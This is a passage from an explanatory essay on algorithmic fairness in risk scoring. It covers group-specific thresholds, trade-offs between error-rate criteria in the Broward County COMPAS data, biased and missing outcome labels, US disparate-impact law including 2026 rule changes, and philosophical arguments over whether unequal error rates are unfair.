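In one example, the cost of complying is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but its average is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. Without any incentive, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second comply. If the true positive rate is 50 percentage points above the false positive rate, making a positive decision worth 2 to members of the second group and nothing to members of the first brings compliance to 50% in both. The institution removes the inequality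 in its predictions by attaching different consequences to the same decision. Fines that rise with income already do something similar, but fines that depended on race would be much harder to defend.

Matching the groups' base rates does not always require different consequences for each group. If the first group's costs are twice as spread out, a decision worth 4 to everyone leads 84% of each group to comply. In another of their examples, equal consequences match the base rates only by rewarding people for breaking the rule, and compliance drops to 16% in both groups.

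The model suits tax, regulation and benefit claims, where people can still change what they do, but not predictions based on things they can no longer change, such as a criminal record.

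## Enforcing a criterion: different thresholds for different groups

A court or lender that wants equal error rates can keep its existing risk score and give each group its own threshold. Hardt and colleagues explain how to choose these thresholds using past cases that record each person's score, group and true outcome. The court or lender can use these cases to calculate the error rates each threshold produces in each group. After that, a decision about a new person requires only their score and group. If the score is the best possible estimate of each person's chance of the outcome, no other way of satisfying the criterion does better.

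### Equalizing one error rate

In the invented group of 150 defendants, a threshold of 0.6 gives a false positive rate of 10%. Suppose that in a second group, the same threshold gives a rate of 4% and a threshold of 0.5 gives 10%. A court that uses 0.6 for the first group and 0.5 for the second satisfies predictive equality. To satisfy equal opportunity, it would instead choose thresholds that give both groups the same true positive rate.

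If scores are fine-grained, the court can find a threshold in each group for any rate it wants. Coarse scores allow only some rates. The invented group has only four scores, so its thresholds can produce false positive rates of only 2%, 10%, 28% or 100%. To get a rate of 19%, the court would have to flag everyone with a score of 0.6 or more and a randomly chosen half of those with 0.4.

### Equalizing both error rates

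Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the ROC plot, but a fixed threshold can only put a group somewhere on its own curve. If the score predicts better for one group, that group's curve may be higher everywhere except at the two ends, where the court flags nobody or everybody. Hardt and colleagues point out that even if the curves cross in between, the trade-off there may be poor.

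The usual solution is to add random errors to the decisions about the better-predicted group. At a threshold of 0.4, the court flags 28% of non-reoffenders and 64% of reoffenders in the invented group. Suppose that a threshold in a better-predicted group gives 10% and 55%. The court can flag everyone above that threshold, and also a random fifth of everyone below it:

- False positive rate: 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 28%
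- True positive rate: 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 64%

Both rates now match. A court could also lower the threshold until the rates are 35% and 80%, then spare a random fifth of the people above it. This also produces 28% and 64%, but it affects different people. With the first lottery, a defendant with the lowest possible score can end up in jail by chance, which a judge would find hard to justify to that defendant.

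### Why a single threshold is best without a fairness rule

Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out what group thresholds cost in pretrial detention. They judge a detention rule by its "immediate utility":

**u(d, c) = E[Y·d(X)] − c·E[d(X)]**

X is the known facts about a defendant, and d(X) is the probability that the court detains a person with those facts. Y is 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime when released and 0 otherwise, and E means the average over all defendants. The first term measures the crime that detention prevents. The second is the share of defendants detained, multiplied by c, the harm of one detention measured in prevented crimes. If c is 0.25, society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime.

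Let p be the chance that a person with facts X would commit a violent crime. Averaging over everyone with the same facts replaces Y with p, which gives

**u(d, c) = E[d(X)·(p − c)].**

If c is 0.25, detaining someone whose risk is 40% adds 0.15 to total utility, and detaining someone whose risk is 10% subtracts 0.15. Utility is therefore highest when the court detains everyone whose risk is at least c and releases everyone else. Race may help to estimate a person's risk, but the threshold is the same for every race.

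Now suppose that the court must also satisfy predictive equality. The best rule still detains the riskiest people within each group. To see why, imagine a court that detains five people with a 10% risk and releases nine members of the same group with a 50% risk. On average, 4.5 of the five and 4.5 of the nine would commit no violent crime. If the court detains the nine instead of the five, the expected number of false positives stays the same, but the court prevents 4.5 crimes instead of 0.5.

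Swaps like this improve any rule that doesn't detain strictly in order of risk, so the best rule sets a threshold for each group. These thresholds generally differ, because a single threshold would produce equal false positive rates only by coincidence. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that group thresholds are also best when the rates may differ by up to a set amount.

### What equal false positive rates cost in Broward County

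To estimate this loss, Corbett-Davies and colleagues took 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and used arrest for a violent crime within two years as the outcome. Their own risk model, which they trained without race, was slightly more accurate than COMPAS. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share with a medium or high COMPAS score.

With a single threshold, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The next table shows the estimated downsides of removing such gaps.

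| Rule | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

If the court had 1,000 defendants, it would detain 300 under any of these rules. Predictive equality would equalize false positive rates by lowering the threshold for white defendants and raising it for Black defendants. Compared with the single threshold, it would detain about 42 more white defendants and release the same number of riskier Black defendants.

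The single threshold harms Black defendants who would commit no violent crime, because the court detains them at more than twice the rate of their white counterparts. Under predictive equality, the court jails some white defendants at a level of risk at which it would release a Black defendant. Predictive equality also harms the victims of the additional crimes, many of whom would be Black if Huq is right about violent crime.

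Some of this harm comes from keeping the detention rate at 30%. A court could instead raise the threshold only for Black defendants. It would then jail nobody just to equalize the rates, but it would detain fewer people and violent crime would rise by more than 7%. All these estimates count rearrests as crimes, which is why Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute claims of this kind.

Equal opportunity can have a similar drawback. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, use data on 18,000 patients from a US health survey to predict who has diabetes. They assume that screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. If doctors use that threshold for everyone, they miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes but less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. If they use thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients, they miss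 0.7% of those with diabetes in each group.

White patients with a risk between 0.9% and 1.5% then get tests that are not worth the trouble, while Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% miss tests that would benefit them. The doctors withhold tests from the group more likely to have diabetes, even though there is no shortage. Few people would accept these harms to close a gap of less than two percentage points. The gap in Broward is 18 points and concerns people's liberty, so the case for accepting some harm there is much stronger.

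### Why the same threshold gives different error rates

A court can hold everyone to the same standard and still make more errors against one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, attribute this to infra-marginality. Whether a court applies the same standard to two groups depends on how it treats people at the margin, whose risk is right at the threshold. But error rates are averages that also include people far from the margin, and groups differ in how many such people they have.

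Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulate two populations with the same average risk, but one has more high-risk people. With a single threshold, that population has higher detention and false positive rates. The invented groups below, of 100 people each, show how this happens with a threshold of 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 50% risk | 50 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 50 people with a 10% risk | 80 people with a 25% risk |
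| Expected reoffenders | 30 | 30 |
| Detained | 50 | 20 |
| Detained, but would not reoffend | 25 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 25/70 = 36% | 10/70 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 5/30 = 17% | 20/30 = 67% |

Predictive equality and equal opportunity both fail by a wide margin here, even though the base rates are equal and every detainee in either group has the same 50% risk. The failure therefore doesn't come from unequal base rates, the source of the conflict between fairness standards in Chouldechova's identity. To equalize the false positive rates, the court would have to release 30 of the 50 high-risk people in group A or detain 20 of the 80 lower-risk people in group B.

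The false positive rate also depends on whom the police arrest. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start to enforce minor drug laws, mostly against Black people. The new defendants have a low risk of violence, so the court releases them. They add to the denominator of the false positive rate but not the numerator, so the rate for Black defendants falls. In ProPublica's data, about 1,640 more low-risk defendants would lower that rate from 45% to the white rate of 23%. No existing defendant's label would change, and Black people would be worse off because of the extra arrests.

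Making predictions less accurate can also lower a group's false positive rate. In Broward, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that a model predicted violent crime about equally well for both races, scoring 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The higher false positive rate for Black defendants therefore did not come from poorer information about them. They then discarded information by giving low-risk and high-risk Black defendants the same average score. The false positive rates became equal once accuracy for Black defendants fell to 0.57. At that point, the court would be choosing which Black defendants to detain largely by chance rather than by risk.

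Predictive equality alone would not expose this manoeuvre, but equalized odds would, because a worse score generally catches fewer reoffenders at the same false positive rate.

### Can a single threshold be unfair?

Applying the same threshold to everyone can be unfair if the risk scores are unfair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves describe an official who wants to release every white defendant and applies a 30% threshold to everyone. In both races, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official uses criminal records to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the court detains only Black defendants, those with a score of 40%.

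Comparing error rates would reveal that something was wrong. If 20 of every 100 Black defendants are in the 40% category, 12 of those 20 would not reoffend. The false positive rate is then 15% for Black defendants (12 of the 80 who would not reoffend) and zero for white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a bank can discriminate in a similar way by scoring applicants on their neighbourhood alone and ignoring individual residents' good credit records.

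However, an honestly built score can produce the same gap. Hardt and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot always distinguish the two cases using only statistics on scores, groups and outcomes. In one of their scenarios, the most accurate score relies partly on a fact closely tied to group membership, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, it relies only on a fact like wealth, which directly affects whether someone repays a loan. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, but these statistics are identical in both scenarios. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to know what the inputs mean and how they cause the outcome.

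Given this uncertainty, Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positive to false negative rates is a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the predictions add to an earlier injustice, though the difference is not unfair in itself. For COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. On this view, infra-marginality is a good objection to forcing error rates to be equal, but a much weaker objection to checking them. That seems right, since looking at the threshold would never have exposed the official in the example.

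Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that group thresholds leave both groups worse off. They calculate that if the best threshold in Broward is 25%, equal false positive rates require thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, but its argument works only in this order.) The court would then detain white defendants who are not dangerous enough to justify it and release Black defendants who are dangerous enough to detain, mostly into Black communities.

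This argument assumes that detention does the same harm whoever the defendant is. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that jailing a single parent, for instance, may do more harm than jailing someone without children, and that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm than detaining others. If so, maximizing utility would require a higher threshold for them. This concession supports different thresholds for different groups but not predictive equality, because a court that set thresholds this way would have equal false positive rates only by chance.

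Hellman objects to adding up a community's gains and losses at all. The gains go to other people, as they do under Huq's proposal, so a safer neighbourhood does not compensate a Black defendant for an unfair score.

Hardt and colleagues argue that the decision-maker should bear the burden of poor predictions. This argument has less force in Broward than in lending because it applies where a score predicts worse for one group, and the score's accuracy in Broward was nearly the same for both.

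### Does US law permit group thresholds?

US law probably forbids courts and other public bodies from using race-specific thresholds. Hellman explains that when the government explicitly classifies people by race and treats them differently, even with good intentions, judges apply "strict scrutiny" and uphold the policy only if a compelling public interest justifies it. A rule that labels white defendants high-risk from a score of 6 and Black defendants from a score of 8 would be unlikely to survive. Its chances have fallen further since Hellman wrote, because the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

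Balancing error rates across races is easier to justify legally than using a different threshold for each race. According to Hellman, the designers of a score may aim for that balance as long as they do not classify anyone by race to achieve it. They might also be allowed to use race to decide which other facts a model considers. For example, if unstable housing predicted reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, a model could consider it only for white defendants. Hellman compares this to police searching for a suspect of the race a victim described, which a federal appeals court did not treat as racial discrimination. Such a model may be more accurate, but it does not guarantee equal error rates.

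A defendant is also unlikely to win a constitutional case by showing that error rates are unequal. The defendant would have to prove that officials chose the tool because of its effect on a racial group, not merely in spite of it.

Some statutes also prohibit "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms one group without a good justification. The doctrine comes from a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion, although the diploma had little to do with the work. A lender that wrongly refused many more Black applicants than white ones could face a disparate impact claim. But the doctrine has never required equal rates, because a lender can defend a disparity by showing that its policy has a legitimate purpose.

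The federal government is now abandoning disparate-impact liability. An executive order of April 2025 made it policy to end it "to the maximum degree possible". A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, issued a rule providing that the Act "does not authorize disparate-impact liability" (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

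An executive order cannot repeal a statute. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment, age discrimination and housing, but it has never decided whether the credit statute allows them. The CFPB argues that this statute, unlike some other laws, does not mention effects. Its previous rule relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, one of which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether judges will accept the new reading.

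The credit statute still prohibits discrimination by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction, so a bank could hardly adopt the race-specific thresholds that Hardt and colleagues tested. The main exception was the special purpose credit programme, which let a lender offer credit to a class of people who would probably not qualify under its normal standards. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that lenders may no longer define that class by race, colour, national origin or sex.

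On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the rule, challenging both the limits on special purpose programmes and the end of disparate-impact liability. Rouzer (2026) describes the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs. It is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. If the plaintiffs win, lenders could again offer programmes for particular racial groups, the closest US credit law has come to permitting group thresholds.

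## When the recorded outcome is not the true one

A court or lender that wants to equalize error rates has to sort past cases by their true outcome, but it has only records. Police never hear about many crimes, and they sometimes arrest innocent people. Refused loan applicants and detained defendants have no recorded outcome. These flaws affect the two error rates differently, so a criterion can seem to be met when it isn't, or the reverse.

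### Missed offences and false arrests

Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people each include 400 who commit a crime. A tool flags 70% of the offenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups. Its false positive rate is therefore 20% and its false negative rate 30% in each, and both criteria hold. Police arrest 50% of the offenders in group A and 80% in group B, whether or not the tool flagged them. An auditor who treats arrest as the outcome gets these results:

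| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an arrest | 200 | 320 |
| Of these, not flagged | 60 | 96 |
| Measured false negative rate | 60/200 = 30% | 96/320 = 30% |
| People without an arrest | 800 | 680 |
| Of these, flagged | 260 | 176 |
| Measured false positive rate | 260/800 = 32.5% | 176/680 = 25.9% |

In group A, 200 offenders escape arrest and enter the records as law-abiding. The tool correctly flagged 140 of them, but the auditor counts those 140 as false positives, along with the 120 real false positives. In group B, only 80 offenders escape arrest. The measured false negative rates are still correct because the offenders whom the police catch are a fair sample of all offenders.

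The auditor would wrongly conclude that the tool, which treats both groups alike, is harder on innocent members of group A. Hellman's advice to take unequal error rates as a warning about the data would be sound here, but a court that raised the threshold for group A until the measured rates matched would help the wrong group. Innocent people in group B, where police catch more offenders, would then be more likely to be flagged than innocent people in group A.

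Now suppose that police also arrest 10% of the people in group B who committed no crime. These 60 people enter the records as offenders. The tool correctly left 48 of them unflagged, but the auditor counts those 48 as false negatives. The measured false negative rate in group B rises to 144/380, or 37.9%, while the measured false positive rate rises only slightly, from 25.9% to 26.5%.

Missed offences therefore distort predictive equality, and false arrests distort equal opportunity. Let h be the share of people without an arrest who did offend, and f the share of people with an arrest who did not. If arrests do not depend on the flag, then:

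- Measured FPR = (1 − h) × FPR + h × TPR
- Measured FNR = (1 − f) × FNR + f × (1 − FPR)

For group A, h is 25%, which gives 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 70% = 32.5%.

Arrests may well depend on the same facts as the flag, because risk scores use earlier arrests and police may watch people they have arrested before more closely. If police caught 60% of the flagged offenders in group A and 30% of the others, the measured false negative rate would be 36/204, or 18%, instead of the true 30%. Missed offences would then distort equal opportunity as well. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, prove that missed offences leave the false negative rate undistorted only if the tool flags hidden and recorded reoffenders equally often. They think it more likely that hidden reoffenders have lower scores, which would make the true rate higher than the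 measured one.

### How missed offences could change the COMPAS figures

Fogliato and colleagues apply this reasoning to ProPublica's data. For simplicity, they assume that nobody was falsely arrested and that the records for Black defendants are complete. They then ask what would follow if white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants, but some had escaped arrest.

In ProPublica's table, that would mean about 296 hidden reoffenders among the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest. The true error rates depend on how many of the 296 had a higher-risk label:

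| Hidden white reoffenders with a higher-risk label | White false positive rate | White false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 60% |
| 52%, as among recorded white reoffenders | 16% | 48% |
| All | 4% | 37% |
| *Recorded rates for Black defendants* | *45%* | *28%* |

Both gaps remain in every row even though the base rates are equal here, and the gap in false positive rates is usually wider than in the records. This weakens the common explanation that COMPAS had unequal error rates only because the base rates differed.

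Northpointe's defence also becomes weaker. In the middle row, the higher-risk label would be right for 77% of the white defendants who received it and 63% of the Black defendants, so a judge should trust it less for Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that as few as 20 hidden reoffenders would be enough for a standard statistical test to reject the claim that COMPAS is calibrated across races, if all of them were white and had a score of 8. That is the worst case, but 30 would be enough even if arrests had missed no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score.

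Hidden offences can also make a calibrated tool look biased. A score that the same researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. But the score could have been calibrated if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest and were distributed across the scores in the right way.

The records are probably more misleading for some crimes than for others. According to Fogliato and colleagues, surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Unequal enforcement seems to play a much smaller part in arrests for violent crime, though the evidence is limited. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore describe predicting arrests for violent crime as a partial remedy, and the 2017 estimate of how much predictive equality would reduce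 public safety in Broward used such arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, however, argue that arrests for violent crime are racially biased too.

Some objections to predictive policing would remain even if crime records were accurate. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares an algorithm that sends patrols to places with a lot of past crime with one that responds to footage from evenly spaced cameras. A city could equalize their false positive rates by demanding stronger evidence from the first system. On the paper's account, the first would still be less fair, because past crime often predicts future crime only as a result of segregation and disinvestment, whereas footage would be good evidence in a just society too. The objection is to the kind of evidence used, so neither more accurate records nor equal error rates would answer it.

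### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 630 repay and 70 default. It never learns whether the other 300 would have repaid.

| | If 100 of the 300 would have repaid | If 200 of the 300 would have repaid |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 100/730 = 14% | 200/830 = 24% |
| False positive rate | 70/270 = 26% | 70/170 = 41% |

The lender's records are identical in both cases. The lender cannot count the refused applicants who would have repaid, so it cannot calculate the false negative rate. It can count its bad loans, but it cannot calculate the false positive rate either, because that also requires the number of refused applicants who would have defaulted.

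If a court orders pretrial detention for everyone the tool flags, it cannot identify the false positives, because it cannot tell which of those defendants would not have reoffended if released. It can count the released defendants who reoffend, but to calculate the false negative rate, it would also need to know how many detained defendants would have reoffended.

In each setting, errors that harm the applicant or defendant are not recorded, so the criterion that guards against them is the harder one to check. Predictive parity is much easier to audit, because any lender's files include the share of approved borrowers who repay.

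The lender could fill the gap in the data with one number per group, the share of all applicants who would repay. If it knew that this share was 73%, it could deduce that 100 of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid, and then calculate both error rates. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) makes the same point about bail, where the missing number is the misconduct rate if the court released everyone.

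Guessing that number is risky. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if a lender fills in the missing outcomes with estimates, the measured true positive rate equals the real one multiplied by

κ = (people who would really repay) / (people who would repay according to the completed data).

If the lender in the example assumes that 100 refused applicants would have repaid when 200 would have, κ is 830/730, or 1.14. The lender's measured true positive rate is then 86%, but the real rate is 76%. Two groups with the same real rate will seem to fail equal opportunity whenever κ differs between them.

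### Learning from lenient judges

Researchers therefore try to estimate counterfactual error rates, the rates that would have been observed if the court had released everyone or the lender had approved everyone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that many arguments about cash bail depend on what detained people would have done, which no data can establish without further assumptions.

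The most direct method is an experiment. A lender could approve a random sample of applicants regardless of their scores and see who repays. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that such a sample causes economic and social harm. A court could hardly release defendants at random if it believed some were dangerous.

Courts often come close to this experiment when they assign cases to judges at random, because strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 70% of defendants, and 28% of those released miss court or commit a crime. For judges who release 80% and 90%, the figures are 31% and 34%. Extending this linear trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 37%, an estimate of the missing number for the whole group.

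Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used this method on 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, which courts had assigned almost at random to 268 bail judges. They estimate that if judges had released every defendant, 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would have engaged in misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being rearrested.

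They then tested a prediction model that did not use race and recommended release for 73% of defendants, the same share that judges released. The same extrapolation gave the share of each group that the model would release and that would then engage in misconduct, which was 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Dividing these shares by the misconduct rates gives the counterfactual false negative rates:

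- White defendants: 22.6/34.6 = 65%
- Black defendants: 21.3/43.6 = 49%

The model failed equal opportunity by a wide margin, but its gap in false positive rates was only a few percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the disparity was therefore unequal leniency towards people who would miss court or be rearrested, and an auditor who checked only predictive equality might have found nothing wrong. Averaged over both kinds of defendant, the model recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. That is about three quarters of the total racial gap in its recommendations. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied the method to judges in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* and found an equivalent share of two thirds.

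An auditor who used only the defendants whom judges had released would have underestimated the 7.9-point gap by 1.2 points. This error from missing outcomes was small, probably because New York judges release most defendants. There is no reason to expect such a small error in a court that detains most of them.

The method has two weaknesses. The first is that no New York judge releases every defendant, though some release 85% or more, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) acknowledge in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. The defendants whom even lenient judges detain may be riskier than the trend suggests. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* addresses this by calculating a range of possible misconduct rates, which gives a range for the racial disparity instead of a single figure. The second is that the method fills in missing outcomes but does not correct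 biased ones. Misconduct still includes rearrest, so any bias in whom the police arrest remains in the results.

### Do fairness constraints reduce the accuracy that matters?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a fairness constraint does not reduce public safety as long as it corrects for no more bias than the arrest data contain. Their reasons are that arrests are biased and that the tools predict rearrest for any crime, although courts care most about violent crime.

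They used statistical methods to compare 60,789 COMPAS scores between otherwise similar people of different races. Depending on the method, Black people had scores 12% to 19% higher. A simple model trained on the same data widened the gap. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to count as high-risk under the original scores, and 2.66 times as likely under the model.

In the next step, they constrained the model in two ways. One version had to give low-risk labels to Black people and others at the same rate, and the other aimed for equalized odds. Equal label rates lowered the model's accuracy for Black people from 76% to 53%. But the model's target was the COMPAS score itself, so this drop means only that the new model disagreed with COMPAS more often. To learn more, they compared the labels with rearrest records for 1,244 people, 441 of whom police had rearrested within two years.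 Adding up their counts for both groups gives these totals:

| | High-risk labels | High-risk but not rearrested | Low-risk but rearrested | Labels that matched the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before equal label rates | 300 | 90 | 231 | 74% |
| After equal label rates | 23 | 3 | 421 | 66% |
| Before equalized odds | 431 | 141 | 151 | 77% |
| After equalized odds | 219 | 39 | 261 | 76% |

The model with equal label rates achieved that equality by classifying almost everyone as low-risk. A model that classified everyone as low-risk would have matched the records 65% of the time.

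The equalized-odds model looks better because its accuracy hardly changed. It wrongly labeled 102 fewer people high-risk but missed 110 more people who were rearrested, much as a higher threshold would have done. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each error is, which accuracy does not measure. The model also did not satisfy equalized odds on the rearrest records, since it missed 51% of the Black people who were rearrested and 72% of the others.

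The argument is weakest in its step from arrests to crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai never measure offending, and they accept that a constraint could correct too much or too little. Their best evidence of bias concerns drugs, where Black people make up 29% of arrests but an estimated 12.5% of users. This suggests police catch Black users more often, not that they arrest Black people who use no drugs. It is therefore evidence of missed offences by white people, and the natural correction would be to give more white people a high-risk label. Both constrained models instead gave fewer high-risk labels to Black people and everyone else.

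The argument is stronger about the seriousness of the crime. Someone rearrested for drug possession may pose no danger, so a low-risk label could be right for the court's purpose. But accuracy is a poor guide when violent crime is rare. At the 17.3% rate of violent rearrest in the Broward data, about 215 of the 1,244 people would be violent reoffenders. The model with equal label rates flagged only 23 people, so it would miss at least 192 of the violent reoffenders and still be right about most people.

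The mortgage evidence has a similar gap. It comes from an earlier study, by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou, of US mortgage applications from 2019. A fairness constraint reduced the racial difference in approval rates from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and by 6% for others. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants.

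"Accuracy" here means agreement with lenders' past decisions, because the data record approvals and not repayment. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that disagreeing with biased lenders need not be a mistake. But nobody knows how many of the extra borrowers would have repaid, so it is unclear which of the extra approvals corrected an injustice and which were bad loans. Testing equal opportunity on such data would work against an applicant whom lenders had wrongly refused, because the data would count that person as someone who deserved refusal.

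Better evidence that fairness can require little sacrifice comes from New York. Arnold and colleagues examined a conventional risk model that gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, partly because the Black defendants were more likely to have a felony conviction. They estimated such differences for every fact the model used, subtracted them, and fitted the model again, this time correcting for the missing outcomes of detained defendants.

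The new model had no racial gap of this kind, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. Filling in the missing outcomes lowered the error by about 12.5% on its own, and removing the racial gap raised it only slightly. However, the adjustment uses each defendant's race, so it may be illegal in the United States. This model's accuracy, too, partly reflects how well it predicts whom the police arrest.

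## Is an unequal error rate unfair in itself?

A court with perfect records could find that its tool wrongly flags Black defendants more often than white ones and still not know whether the tool is unfair. The gap might be unfair in itself, or only a sign that something else has gone wrong. Philosophers have debated this since about 2020, mostly using invented cases in which the reader knows every relevant fact.

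### Fairness as a question of thresholds

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates have no value of their own. In Long's main example, the organisers of a caving trip want to exclude anyone over six feet tall, because the caves are dangerous for people of that height. They don't know people's heights, so they measure strides and exclude everyone whose stride is 160 or longer. A given stride indicates the same chance of being too tall whether the person is a man or a woman. Among people short enough to go, the organisers exclude 20 of 100 women and 40 of 80 men, so the false positive rates are 20% and 50%. But they never consider anyone's sex, and Long sees no unfairness to men.

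The argument behind this verdict has five steps:

1. Nobody knows the true outcome at the time of the decision, so any procedure exposes people to some risk of a wrong decision.
2. A fair procedure gives proper weight to the interests of the people who bear that risk, and it does so through the threshold.
3. If wrong decisions are equally bad for members of both groups, the groups should have the same threshold.
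4. When one threshold produces unequal false positive rates, equalizing them requires different thresholds.
5. Equalizing the rates would therefore give some people's interests the wrong weight.

In the simplest version of the second step, the threshold depends only on how bad each mistake is. For example, if a wrongful exclusion is four times as bad as a wrongful inclusion, the threshold is 80%. Long admits that jail is harder to fit into such a calculation, because needless detention may violate a person's rights as well as harm them.

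By the same reasoning, Long thinks calibration does matter. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone with an 8. A Black defendant with that score has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, twice the chance for a white defendant. The judge has in effect set a lower threshold for detaining Black defendants.

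Long overstates one part of the argument by saying that, with a calibrated score and a single threshold, the group with the higher base rate will have the higher false positive rate. This is usually true, but not always. Suppose the threshold is 50%. In one group of 100, 60 people have a 90% risk and 40 have a 10% risk. In another group of 100, 50 people have a 60% risk and 50 have a 20% risk. The first group has the higher base rate (58% against 40%) but the lower false positive rate (14% against 33%). Equalizing the false positive rates would still require different thresholds, so the argument holds, but the group that needs the higher threshold is not always the one with the higher base rate.

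The second step is easier to dispute, because it assumes that fairness depends only on what the decision-maker knows. Long considers a case where the organisers know everyone's height. Fifty men and 100 women are short enough, but there are only 120 places. A fair lottery gives each of them the same one-in-five chance of missing out, so the rate of exclusion among suitable people should be the same for both sexes. Long thinks predictive equality is appealing because of cases like this, and that it no longer serves a purpose when nobody knows who is suitable. Someone who believes that a short man has the same claim to a place whether or not the organisers can tell he is short will not accept this.

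The argument applies equally to false negatives, as Long says. If the stride test misses a larger share of tall women than of tall men, closing that gap would also require two thresholds, one for women and one for men.

### When the label brings help

Long also imagines a court that gives money to defendants with a high risk of rearrest. With the COMPAS scores from Broward County, the court would have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants or a lower one for white defendants to equalize false positive rates. Some white defendants would then receive money while Black defendants with the same risk received none, and it is hard to believe that fairness requires this.

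This case is a counterexample to the view that false positive rates should be equal whatever the label does to people. It is less clearly a counterexample to the view that groups should have equal rates of the errors that harm them. When a positive label brings money, the harmful error is a false negative, so equal opportunity is the criterion that fits the second view.

Switching to equal opportunity does not change the recommendation, though. COMPAS missed 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white ones, so closing that gap also requires a lower threshold for white defendants or a higher one for Black defendants. But some white defendants would now have a serious complaint, because almost half of those the programme meant to help would get nothing. Lowering the threshold only for white defendants would help some of them, and Black defendants would lose nothing unless the budget was fixed.

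Castro, in *Just Machines*, presents a similar case, in which a court offers free anger management counselling to defendants with a high risk of violence. Men are more likely to be violent, and the tool is calibrated but imperfect. Castro says it would behave much like an invented risk tool described earlier in the paper, whose figures give these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would not offend, but offered counselling | 40/120 = 33% | 10/90 = 11% |
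| Would offend, but not offered counselling | 20/180 = 11% | 20/60 = 33% |

(Castro gives the rates in the first row as 2/15 and 1/15, which are shares of all defendants instead of those who would not offend.)

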